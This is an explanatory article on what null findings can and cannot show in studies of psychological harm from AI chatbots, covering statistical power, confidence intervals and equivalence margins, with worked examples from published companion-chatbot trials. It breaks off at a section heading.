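# What null findings can and cannot show in AI psychological harm evaluations

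## What does it mean to say that testing found no harm?

A psychological harm evaluation of an AI chatbot tests whether it harms the people who talk to it, for example through deeper loneliness, a reliance they find hard to give up, or thoughts of suicide. University researchers, chatbot companies and the advocacy groups that monitor those companies all run these evaluations. Some end in a null finding, meaning that the evaluation did not detect the harm it was looking for. Companies, and sometimes researchers and regulators, then describe the product as safe. Whether the data support that description depends on how many people took part, who they were, how long the study ran, what it measured and how common the harm is regardless of chatbot use.

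One such description comes from Alongside, a company whose chatbot helps pupils in American middle and high schools with stress, sleep and friendships. Alongside (2025) announced that 76 percent of high-risk students reported no suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) after three months with the chatbot, which it presented as a way to meet young people's needs "without compromising safety or accountability". This goes further than claiming "no harm", since it suggests that the chatbot protects students.

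Three things would have to be true for the claim to hold. First, without the app, fewer of those students would have been free of suicidal thoughts. The announcement gives no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts come and go, so some students would have improved in three months without any help. Second, the students who answered after three months would have to resemble those who had stopped answering. Third, they would have to answer candidly. Education Week (2026) reported that the app alerts school counsellors and administrators when a chat turns to a high-risk topic, and a student who knows this may prefer to keep quiet.

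The announcement credits its outcome figures to research at Northwestern University, but the published evaluation by a Northwestern team is much more modest. In *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025) compared users' answers before and after they started using the app. Two of the six authors work for the company. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance, the team found that distress fell among students who began with elevated distress, in groups of 20 students at one month and 42 at three months. They concluded that there "may be short-term benefits" and called for further studies.

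Outside testing also produced mixed results. The advocacy group Common Sense Media rated Alongside "low" risk, but its testing for *AI Mental Health Apps* found at least one disclosure of suicidal ideation that the system had labelled "Risk Level: None". Alongside may well help the students who use it, but the evidence for that is weaker than the 76 percent figure suggests.

### Three meanings of "no harm found"

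A finding of no harm can mean that nobody looked for it. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews studies of chatbots that deliver a common talking treatment for depression and anxiety. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot (an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whatever the cause). But the reviewers also noted that adverse event reporting was inconsistent and often missing. If researchers never asked participants about harm, their study can add zero events to the total, just like a study whose researchers asked every week and found none.

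In other cases researchers looked for harm and detected none. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a therapy chatbot for students, no serious adverse event occurred and no participant reported feeling worse. The researchers concluded that, with proper safeguards, chatbots can enter mental health settings "without immediate harm". That conclusion covers only immediate harm, and it depends on the safeguards. Therapists could monitor the exchanges, and any mention of self-harm went to a human for follow-up. We can infer little from this result about a 13-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot alone late at night.

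A researcher can say much more when the data rule out harm above a stated size. To do this, researchers must set a margin, the largest harm they would still count as acceptable, before they see the data. The study must also be precise enough to place the true effect below that margin, which an equivalence test checks formally. Alongside's announcement contains no such statement and gives no margin, so readers can't tell how large a harm "safe" is meant to rule out.

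Medical statisticians have objected for decades to treating "not detected" as "not there." In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticized the habit of calling a trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between treatments. They wrote that such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real. A conventional test also finds a significant difference 5 percent of the time when none exists, so the trial could barely distinguish the two situations. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible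 with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

Even with many weak studies, readers can miss a real effect if they only count the null findings. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five showed a statistically significant effect. When researchers pooled all the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent. A harmful drug or chatbot could likewise produce null findings in 19 of 24 studies.

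Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all, and then look for an estimate of the effect's size. They add that proper studies matter more when the possible harm is more serious or more people are exposed.

### How many minors use chatbots, and what could go wrong

In three surveys, a clear majority of young people had used AI chatbots, though the samples and questions differed. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, in which 67 percent had used one. The share was 58 percent at ages 9 to 12, 71 percent at 13 to 15 and 77 percent at 16 to 17. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, covered in Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, put the share at 64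 percent, with more than one in four teenagers using chatbots daily. In a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, the share was 90 percent, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Emotional use is harder to measure. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when "sad, angry, nervous or stressed" as of November 2025, up from 13.1 percent a year before. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports emotional use by nearly 3 percent of adolescents in England, with markedly higher use among vulnerable young people. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in definition, including RAND's decision to survey people up to the age of 21. RAND estimates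 that the American share amounts to about 8.2 million people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, that would be 820 young people, and a study of a few hundred users would most likely include none of them.

The harms differ widely in how common and severe they are and in how long they take to appear. Loneliness is common and usually mild, and it can shift within weeks. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54 percent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to give up, takes longer because a habit has to form. There is no good count of it among children. As a rough indication, 20 percent of young AI users, and 42 percent of daily users, said that a month without AI would be hard, though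 many of them may have been thinking of homework.

Depression is less common than loneliness, more serious, and can take months to develop. It also tends to begin at the age when chatbot use rises quickly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak age of onset for mental disorders at 14.5 years, so many teenagers will become depressed while using a chatbot that did not cause their depression.

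Delusions, fixed false beliefs that resist contrary evidence, are much rarer and can be devastating. Much of what researchers know about chatbots and delusions comes from individual case reports, some describing symptoms that emerged after long, intense use. Suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers. In a 2021 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than one in five high school students had seriously considered suicide and one in ten had attempted it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How behavioral health app BeMe is aiming to connect with teens*. Deaths are far rarer than attempts. Self-harm or suicide might follow a single bad exchange during a crisis, or months of gradual withdrawal from other people. A one-month questionnaire study can therefore provide useful evidence about loneliness but almost none about delusions or deaths.

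### Four kinds of evidence

In a simulated-user test, scripted prompts, human testers or another AI model play the user, and evaluators score the chatbot's replies. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* used this method to examine how popular chatbots respond to adolescents in a health crisis, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* applies it to OpenAI's product for teenagers. Such tests are quick and can explore situations that no ethical researcher would put a child in. The study of health crises had no human participants, so the hospital's research ethics board exempted it from review and the researchers did not need consent. Because these tests directly observe only text, any statement about how a reply would affect a real teenager is an inference.

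A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, then compares the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce suggests that the chatbot caused it. Researchers directly observe only the outcome they chose to measure, usually a questionnaire score, in the people who stayed to the end. Most trials involving young people were designed to show benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pools studies of adolescents and young adults, reports an overall benefit but variable results for generative chatbots, which compose new text in reply. It leaves long-term effects to future research. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* likewise reports short-term improvements in some studies but could not establish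 how long they last.

Observational studies record who uses chatbots and how they fare. They can be large and can cover ordinary use, but they show only associations. The JED Foundation's researchers found that students who turn to AI in emotional distress report worse mental health, and Kayla Anderson, who leads research there, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the AI use contributes to the distress or follows from it. Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This null finding is fairly informative, but hidden differences between users can mask a harm as well as mimic one. For example, if teenagers with attentive parents used chatbots more, their better health could hide harm from the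 chatbots.

Usage and incident data come from products already in use, through company logs, safety flags, complaints, news stories and court cases. Alongside's announcement draws on more than 250,000 chats and activities. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) that parents had sued OpenAI, Google and Character.AI over the suicides of their teenage children, and that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked seven companies what they had done about safety. These sources directly record what users typed and what somebody chose to report. Counts depend heavily on what people look for. Only 6 percent of Alongside's chats mention loneliness explicitly, yet the company judged that about half of the chats about relationships suggest loneliness or exclusion. Some incidents also go unreported because users keep their chats private. RAND found that 63 percent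 of the young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it.

### The statistics, in one invented study

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 of 200 teenagers to chat every day for four weeks with a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support). The other 100 do not use the chatbot. Everyone then fills in a loneliness questionnaire on which higher scores mean more loneliness. The chatbot group averages 51 points and the comparison group averages 50.

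Whether one point is a lot depends on how much teenagers' scores vary. The standard deviation measures that spread. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so this is a very small difference.

The difference might also be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the chatbot had no effect. Here it is about 0.48, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers would report "no significant difference in loneliness". Because the calculation assumes that the chatbot has no effect, a high p-value is not the probability that the chatbot is harmless, though people often misread it that way.

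The confidence interval is more helpful because it gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95 percent confidence level. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages (its standard error) is 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that, about 2.8 points, on each side of the result. It therefore runs from 1.8 points less loneliness to 3.8 points more. The study found "no significant difference", but its results are compatible with anything from a small benefit to a harm of d = 0.38, nearly four times the difference it observed.

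Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the chatbot raised loneliness by 2 points (d = 0.2), this study would have about a 29 percent chance of a significant result, so about seven in ten studies like it would miss the harm. For a 4-point rise, the chance would be about 81 percent. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. The smallest true effect a study would detect with that power is its minimum detectable effect, which is about 4 points here.

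Suppose 20 of the 100 teenagers in the chatbot group say that they have had suicidal thoughts. Whether this suggests that the chatbot did harm depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable population without the exposure. If 20 of the 100 teenagers without the chatbot say the same, the study has found no sign that the chatbot added to the problem, although with groups this small it could easily have missed an increase. Without a base rate, a product can also look better than it is. Suppose 70 percent of high-risk students would be free of suicidal thoughts after three months without any app. Alongside's 76 percent would then be a gain of six percentage points. If the true share were 80 percent, students would have done worse with the app than without it.

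## How large a harm could the chatbot trials have missed?

The main randomised trials of chatbots used for company have produced mostly null findings on loneliness. The smaller trials would probably have missed a small harm and could have missed a moderate one. The two largest gave more precise results, but they compared one chatbot with another, so they can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot.

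### What the trials compared

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults, recruited online, either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they did their task on 6.6 days a week. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had chatted and 77 had played games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships) or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

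The groups did differ for a while on one outcome, the desire to connect, measured by agreement with statements such as "I want or need company right now". On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 after a week against 1.46 for the word-game group, and 1.94 against 1.49 after two weeks. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant, so it may have faded or merely become too small for this trial to detect. The higher scores might reflect an unmet need or a healthy appetite for company, and the questions can't distinguish the two. The difference might also be partly chance. Five outcomes at three surveys make 15 comparisons, and at the usual threshold an average of 0.75 would be significant even if the chatbot had no effect. Two significant results in a row on the same outcome are harder to attribute to chance, though they came from the same people.

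*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot that researchers there had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end. Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. The researchers warned that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

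In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), students in Singapore spent five days chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal, in random order, for at least five minutes a day. Only 52 of the 86 recruits stayed in the analysis. Their self-esteem was higher after journaling than after chatting. The study didn't measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it or the chatbot may have lowered it. Self-esteem was also one of about ten exploratory measures of wellbeing, which makes a chance result more likely.

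The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions for 28 days, combining three kinds of chatbot (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). All nine conditions involved a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial.

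### The smallest harm a trial can reliably detect

The size of the groups largely determines how small a harm a trial can detect. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the effect size d is about √(2/n). A result counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect lay exactly on that line, about half of all trials would fall short of it. For 80 percent of trials to clear the line, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8:

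minimum detectable effect (d) = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With groups of 78 and 77, √(2/n) is about 0.161, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.161, or about 0.45. An even three-way split of the 296 UBC students gives groups of about 99 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.40. For Fang and colleagues, the minimum detectable effect depends on the comparison, because each of the nine conditions had about 109 people, while each kind of chatbot had about 327 across all conversation types. To detect d = 0.1, a trial needs 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,570 people per group.

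| Comparison | People per group | Minimum detectable effect (d) | Chance of missing a harm of d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika or word games | 78 and 77 | 0.45 | 76% |
| UBC, chatbot or journal | about 99 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues, one condition or another | about 109 | 0.38 | 69% |
| Fang and colleagues, one kind of chatbot or another | about 327 | 0.22 | 28% |
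| A trial built to detect d = 0.1 | 1,570 | 0.10 | under 1% |

To see what these numbers mean for users, suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and "very lonely" means more than one standard deviation above the average. Without a chatbot, 15.9 percent of people would be very lonely. A harm of d = 0.45 would raise that to 29 percent, and Guingrich and Graziano's trial would have had a one-in-five chance of missing it. A harm of d = 0.1 would raise it to 18.4 percent. Among a million users, that smaller harm would mean about 25,000 more very lonely people, but only the last trial in the table could reliably detect it.

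The formula overstates the minimum detectable effect for some analyses. Loneliness is fairly stable from month to month, so starting scores can account for much of the variation in final scores. If the two scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the minimum detectable effect by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.7, the UBC figure would fall from 0.40 to 0.28. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88. If the correlation was about as high, their comparison between kinds of chatbot could have detected an effect of roughly 0.10 rather than 0.22. Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups' scores at each survey without this adjustment, so 0.45 remains a fair figure for their trial.

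Ho and colleagues gained precision by having each student do both activities, which largely cancelled out differences between students. With 52 students, they could detect an effect of about 2.8/√52 = 0.39 standard deviations of the difference between a student's two scores. That is close to the UBC figure, though the UBC team had about four times as many people in its chatbot and journal groups combined.

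Researchers can also choose the effect size they want to detect before recruiting anyone. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) was a trial of a single chatbot session, designed to have 80 percent power at d = 0.30, with a target of 220 participants that allowed for dropouts. The simple formula would call for about 350, but the team could plan for fewer because they compared changes in distress, which takes starting scores into account. If the trial had produced a null finding, readers would have known what size of effect it was designed to detect.

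Effects well below 0.45 matter to people who promote chatbots. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app at several universities. Students with the app reported more positive feelings than a control group, with a difference of d = 0.23 at week four and d = 0.33 at week six. If a benefit of d = 0.23 is worth reporting, a harm of that size is worth worrying about, but a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would miss it about seven times in ten.

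### The two versions of the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues changed the main finding between two published versions of their trial. In the March 2025 version, they reported significant differences between conditions. Voice chatbots seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, although this advantage shrank among heavier users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, also linked voice to better emotional wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". In the abstract of the later version, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions and instead emphasised that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

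Both versions describe the same experiment, so the change lies in how the team analysed or interpreted the data. The abstract does not explain the change. One likely reason is the adjustment for daily use, since the March results described people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot. Another is the number of tests. Comparing two kinds of chatbot and two kinds of conversation with a reference version on four outcomes takes 16 tests, before accounting for how much people used the chatbot. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would make 0.8 of them significant on average.

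Adjusting for time spent can make the groups less comparable, because people chose how long to chat after the researchers had assigned them a chatbot, and the assignment influenced that choice. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. People who spent ten minutes a day on text may therefore have differed from people who spent ten minutes on voice, even though the full groups were alike at the start.

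A hypothetical example shows how adjusting for time spent with a chatbot can produce a false effect. Suppose the text and voice groups start out equally lonely. During the trial, half of each group has a bad month, perhaps because of a breakup, and ends with a loneliness score of 60. The other half ends at 40. Neither chatbot has any effect, so both groups average 50. Now suppose the voice chatbot is so engaging that everyone in that group uses it for ten minutes a day, while in the text group only the people having a bad month use theirs that much. Among ten-minute users, the text group averages 60 and the voice group averages 50. After adjusting for time, a researcher would conclude that voice reduces loneliness by ten points compared with text. Starting scores would not reveal the error, because they were recorded before the bad month.

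Adjusting for minutes of use can also hide a real harm. An engaging voice might make people lonelier by keeping them talking when they would otherwise have seen friends. An analysis that compares people with equal minutes would miss this harm because it comes from the extra minutes.

The later null finding is therefore the better answer to whether randomly assigning people one version rather than another changes their loneliness. The trial could still have missed small differences between the kinds of chatbot, up to a limit somewhere between d = 0.10 and d = 0.22, depending on how much the starting scores improved the precision of the estimates.

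### Why worse outcomes among heavy users do not show cause

Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. News coverage focused on this pattern. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it, so the comparison between heavy and light users is observational. Heavier use may have caused the worse outcomes, but this comparison cannot establish that. OpenAI itself described the links between extended use and worse outcomes as correlations rather than causal effects.

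As with the JED Foundation's findings on students, the loneliness may have led to the chatting. Something else could also have caused both. For example, someone who loses a job has more time to chat and fewer colleagues to see. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which deals with part of this problem but doesn't account for anything that happened during the four weeks, such as the bad month in the example above.

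These objections do not show that heavy use is harmless. Loneliness might lead people to chat more, and chatting more might deepen their loneliness. A single correlation would combine both effects. The range of use was also narrow, since even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. A direct test would randomly assign people to different amounts of time, say five minutes or an hour, and compare everyone in each group, including those who didn't keep to their assigned time.

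### A larger trial with a more precise result

The most precise null finding so far comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a project of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal, by altering its internal calculations. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

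After four weeks, people with the warmer, relationship-seeking versions had nearly identical emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing) to people with the colder ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the interval was from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. The emotional health interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.07. The simple formula would give about 0.14 for groups this large, and adjusting for starting scores probably explains most of the gap.

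A null finding this precise is much more informative than one from 155 people. On the invented loneliness scale from the previous section, an effect of 0.05 is half a point. The margin determines whether that is small enough to dismiss.

The same precision allowed Kirk and colleagues to detect that people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). A trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would have had about a 7 percent chance of a significant result for an effect that small, so the smaller trials' null findings do not contradict this result.

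Some other outcomes changed much more. People given the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on 100-point scales for sadness when conversations ended and for intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of all participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for that estimate is weaker, since it rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025) and on a pattern in questionnaire answers rather than a diagnosis. But anyone who looked only at the wellbeing scores would conclude that warmth made no difference to users.

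### Why the comparison group matters

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. If all nine of Fang and colleagues' conditions raised loneliness by d = 0.3, there would be no difference between the groups, and the trial would produce a null finding however many people took part. A trial that compared several brands of cigarette could find no difference in lung cancer for the same reason. Claims of benefit have the same problem. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the MIT and OpenAI trial than at the start, but neither that improvement nor Alongside's 76 percent can be compared with the result for a group that had no chatbot.

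Kirk and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered the same questionnaires a month later. People who discussed emotional topics every weekday had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. This suggests that emotional conversations do no direct harm and look bad only because political ones help a little. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

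Even when a control group does not use a chatbot, what it does instead affects what a trial can detect. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, one group used Replika and the other played word games, and both activities took ten minutes a day alone with a screen. If those ten minutes replace time with friends, both groups lose that time, and comparing them cannot reveal the loss. The design is better suited to testing whether talking to a companion chatbot differs from other solitary typing than whether adding a chatbot to someone's day leaves that person worse off.

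Journaling raises a different difficulty, because writing about one's day may itself help. If it does, a chatbot that matches the journal has also helped, and one that does worse may still have done some good. Results also differ between studies. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The UBC team found no advantage for Sam over journaling and a clear disadvantage compared with a human partner. The same review points out that the UBC students had briefly met their human partners face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier chats. Either could have favoured the human partner.

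A worse result than texting a fellow student is not in itself a harm, but it becomes one if the chatbot takes the fellow student's place. The UBC team did not test that, because they decided who would text whom. Evidence of lasting benefit is also limited. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and described the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness over the long term as still "emerging".

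The most direct test of a "no harm" claim compares chatbot users with people who carry on as usual and only answer the questionnaires, as in the breakup trial. This comparison covers all the effects of using a chatbot, including the time it takes from other activities. But participants know which group they are in, and those who expect a chatbot to help may report feeling better, which could hide a small harm. Adding a third group that plays word games could show whether any harm comes from the conversations or from the time they take up.

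## When does a null result count as evidence that harm is absent?

A null finding counts as evidence that harm is absent when the data rule out every harm large enough to matter. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because its confidence interval always has some width. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) showed psychologists how to test whether an effect falls within a chosen margin around zero instead, which they rarely did. One psychology journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect", and almost all of them based their conclusion on a non-significant result.

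### Testing against a margin

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the chatbot has no effect, and small studies tend not to provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, and researchers reject that assumption only if the data would be unlikely were it true. Under this test, a study that is too small fails to show safety.

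The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose researchers set a margin of d = 0.1 for loneliness.

1. They estimate the difference between the groups and its standard error.
2. They assume that the chatbot raises loneliness by 0.1. If the observed difference lies at least 1.645 standard errors below 0.1, a result that low would occur at most 5 percent of the time under this assumption, so they reject harms of 0.1 or more.
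3. They assume that the chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.1, and check in the same way whether the observed difference lies far enough above −0.1.
4. If both tests succeed, they declare the groups equivalent within 0.1.

Instead of running two one-sided tests, an evaluator can check whether the 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the result, lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. If it does, the groups count as equivalent. The level is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error on its own side.

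A non-inferiority test uses only step 2. The name comes from drug trials, where a company may want to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than the margin. The test suits most safety claims because a large benefit, such as a chatbot making people much less lonely, is not a safety concern.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial had about 77 people per group, which gives a standard error of about 0.161 standard deviations. Even if the observed difference had been exactly zero, the 90 percent interval would have run from −0.26 to 0.26. Zero is only 0.62 standard errors below the 0.1 margin (0.1 ÷ 0.161), and the test requires 1.645. No result from a trial of this size could show equivalence within 0.1, because the interval is wider than the 0.2 between the margins. The trial could pass a non-inferiority test only if the chatbot users finished at least 0.16 standard deviations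 less lonely than the people playing word games.

For an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ margin²

The 1.28 comes from splitting the 20 percent chance of failure equally between two tests. For a margin of 0.1, this gives about 1,710 people per group, and Lakens's exact figure is 1,713. Non-inferiority requires only one test, so the 20 percent isn't split, 0.84 replaces 1.28, and about 1,240 people per group are enough. Both figures assume the chatbot has no effect. If it caused harm of 0.05, the distance to the margin would halve and the non-inferiority test would need four times as many people.

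A study can also show both that a harm exists and that it is smaller than the margin. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional conversations runs from 0.01 to 0.11 worse, so the effect differs significantly from zero but is well inside a margin of 0.2. Guingrich and Graziano's null finding on loneliness is what Lakens calls "undetermined", because their trial showed neither a difference from zero nor equivalence within 0.1.

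### Why a small average shift can matter

A margin as small as 0.1 standard deviations matters because a change that no parent would notice in one child adds up across a population, as it did with loneliness. Suppose that 5 percent of children score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire that clinicians use to decide who needs a closer look. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If every child's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 1.545 above the new average, and 6.1 percent of children now exceed it, about 11,000 more in every million than before.

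| Margin (d) | People per group to show equivalence | Children above the cut-off if the harm equals the margin | Extra children per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,713 | 6.1% | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 429 | 7.4% | 24,000 |
| 0.3 | 191 | 8.9% | 39,000 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 10.7% | 57,000 |

The sample sizes come from Lakens and assume 80 percent power. The other columns assume that scores follow a bell curve and that every child's score shifts by the same amount, but real harm is unlikely to be so even. Suppose the chatbot raises the scores of a random tenth of children by one standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average shift is still 0.1, but 7.1 percent exceed the cut-off, or 21,000 more per million. If the affected tenth were the most cheerful children, hardly any would exceed the cut-off. An equivalence test on averages cannot distinguish these cases.

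A more basic objection is that a higher questionnaire score may not mean illness. Many of the 11,000 would have been just below the cut-off and would now be just above it, with little change in their lives. A diagnosis of depression also requires a clinician to judge how far the symptoms interfere with school, sleep and friendships. Some children might report more distress because talking to a chatbot had made them better at naming it. For these reasons, the table should not be described as a count of new cases of depression. The shift could still be harmful, because an even shift also moves children who were already ill further up the scale. Researchers could settle much of this by interviewing a sample of the children who crossed the cut-off.

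### Choosing the margin before seeing the data

Researchers have to choose the margin, the smallest harm they would worry about, before they see the results, because any null finding passes if the margin is wide enough. A team that has already seen an interval ending at 0.26 could set the margin at 0.3. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) therefore advises researchers to set the smallest effect of interest when they set the sample size, and to state it whenever they claim equivalence.

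The best basis for a margin is evidence about what people notice or what affects their lives. Harms and Lakens give an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients start to call themselves "slightly better" rather than "equal" when their rating changes by about 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller differences as unimportant. A similar chatbot study might establish how much a loneliness score has to rise before teenagers, or their parents, say that things have got worse. That threshold would still apply only to individuals. As the table shows, a harm that no individual notices can still push thousands of children over a cut-off.

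Where no such evidence exists, researchers often fall back on convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used d = 0.10 after finding no substantive basis for another figure. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* offers a model report of an equivalence test with a margin of 0.20, which it justifies by the conventions for small effects in cognitive psychology. That example concerns the effect of memory load on reaction times, and a difference that is negligible there could amount to 24,000 children per million on a depression scale.

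Lakens suggests another fallback: using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect, which is about d = 0.39 with 100 people per group. This makes the limits of a small study visible but, as Lakens says, cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. It would be a perverse rule for product safety, because the company that ran the smallest trial would get the most lenient margin.

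One of Lakens's worked examples shows how large an effect a wide margin can treat as negligible. An experiment with 21 people per group had suggested that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. A replication with 184 people found almost no difference and comfortably passed an equivalence test with a margin of d = 0.48, the effect size that the original experiment had a one-in-three chance of detecting. Setting the margin this way is reasonable for casting doubt on the original result, but a harm of d = 0.48 would raise the share of children above the cut-off from 5 to about 12 percent.

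A sensible margin can also fail when companies use it repeatedly. Harms and Lakens describe a worry in medicine called "bio-creep", in which researchers compare each new treatment with the previous one and accept it as not much worse, until patients receive something ineffective or harmful. They cite research suggesting that this is not a major problem in practice, at least on average. But chatbot companies replace their models far more often than drug companies replace drugs. If a company used a margin of 0.1 and compared each version only with the last, five releases could add up to a harm of nearly 0.5 without failing any test. Comparing every version with the same group, such as people without a chatbot, would prevent this.

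### What a Bayes factor adds

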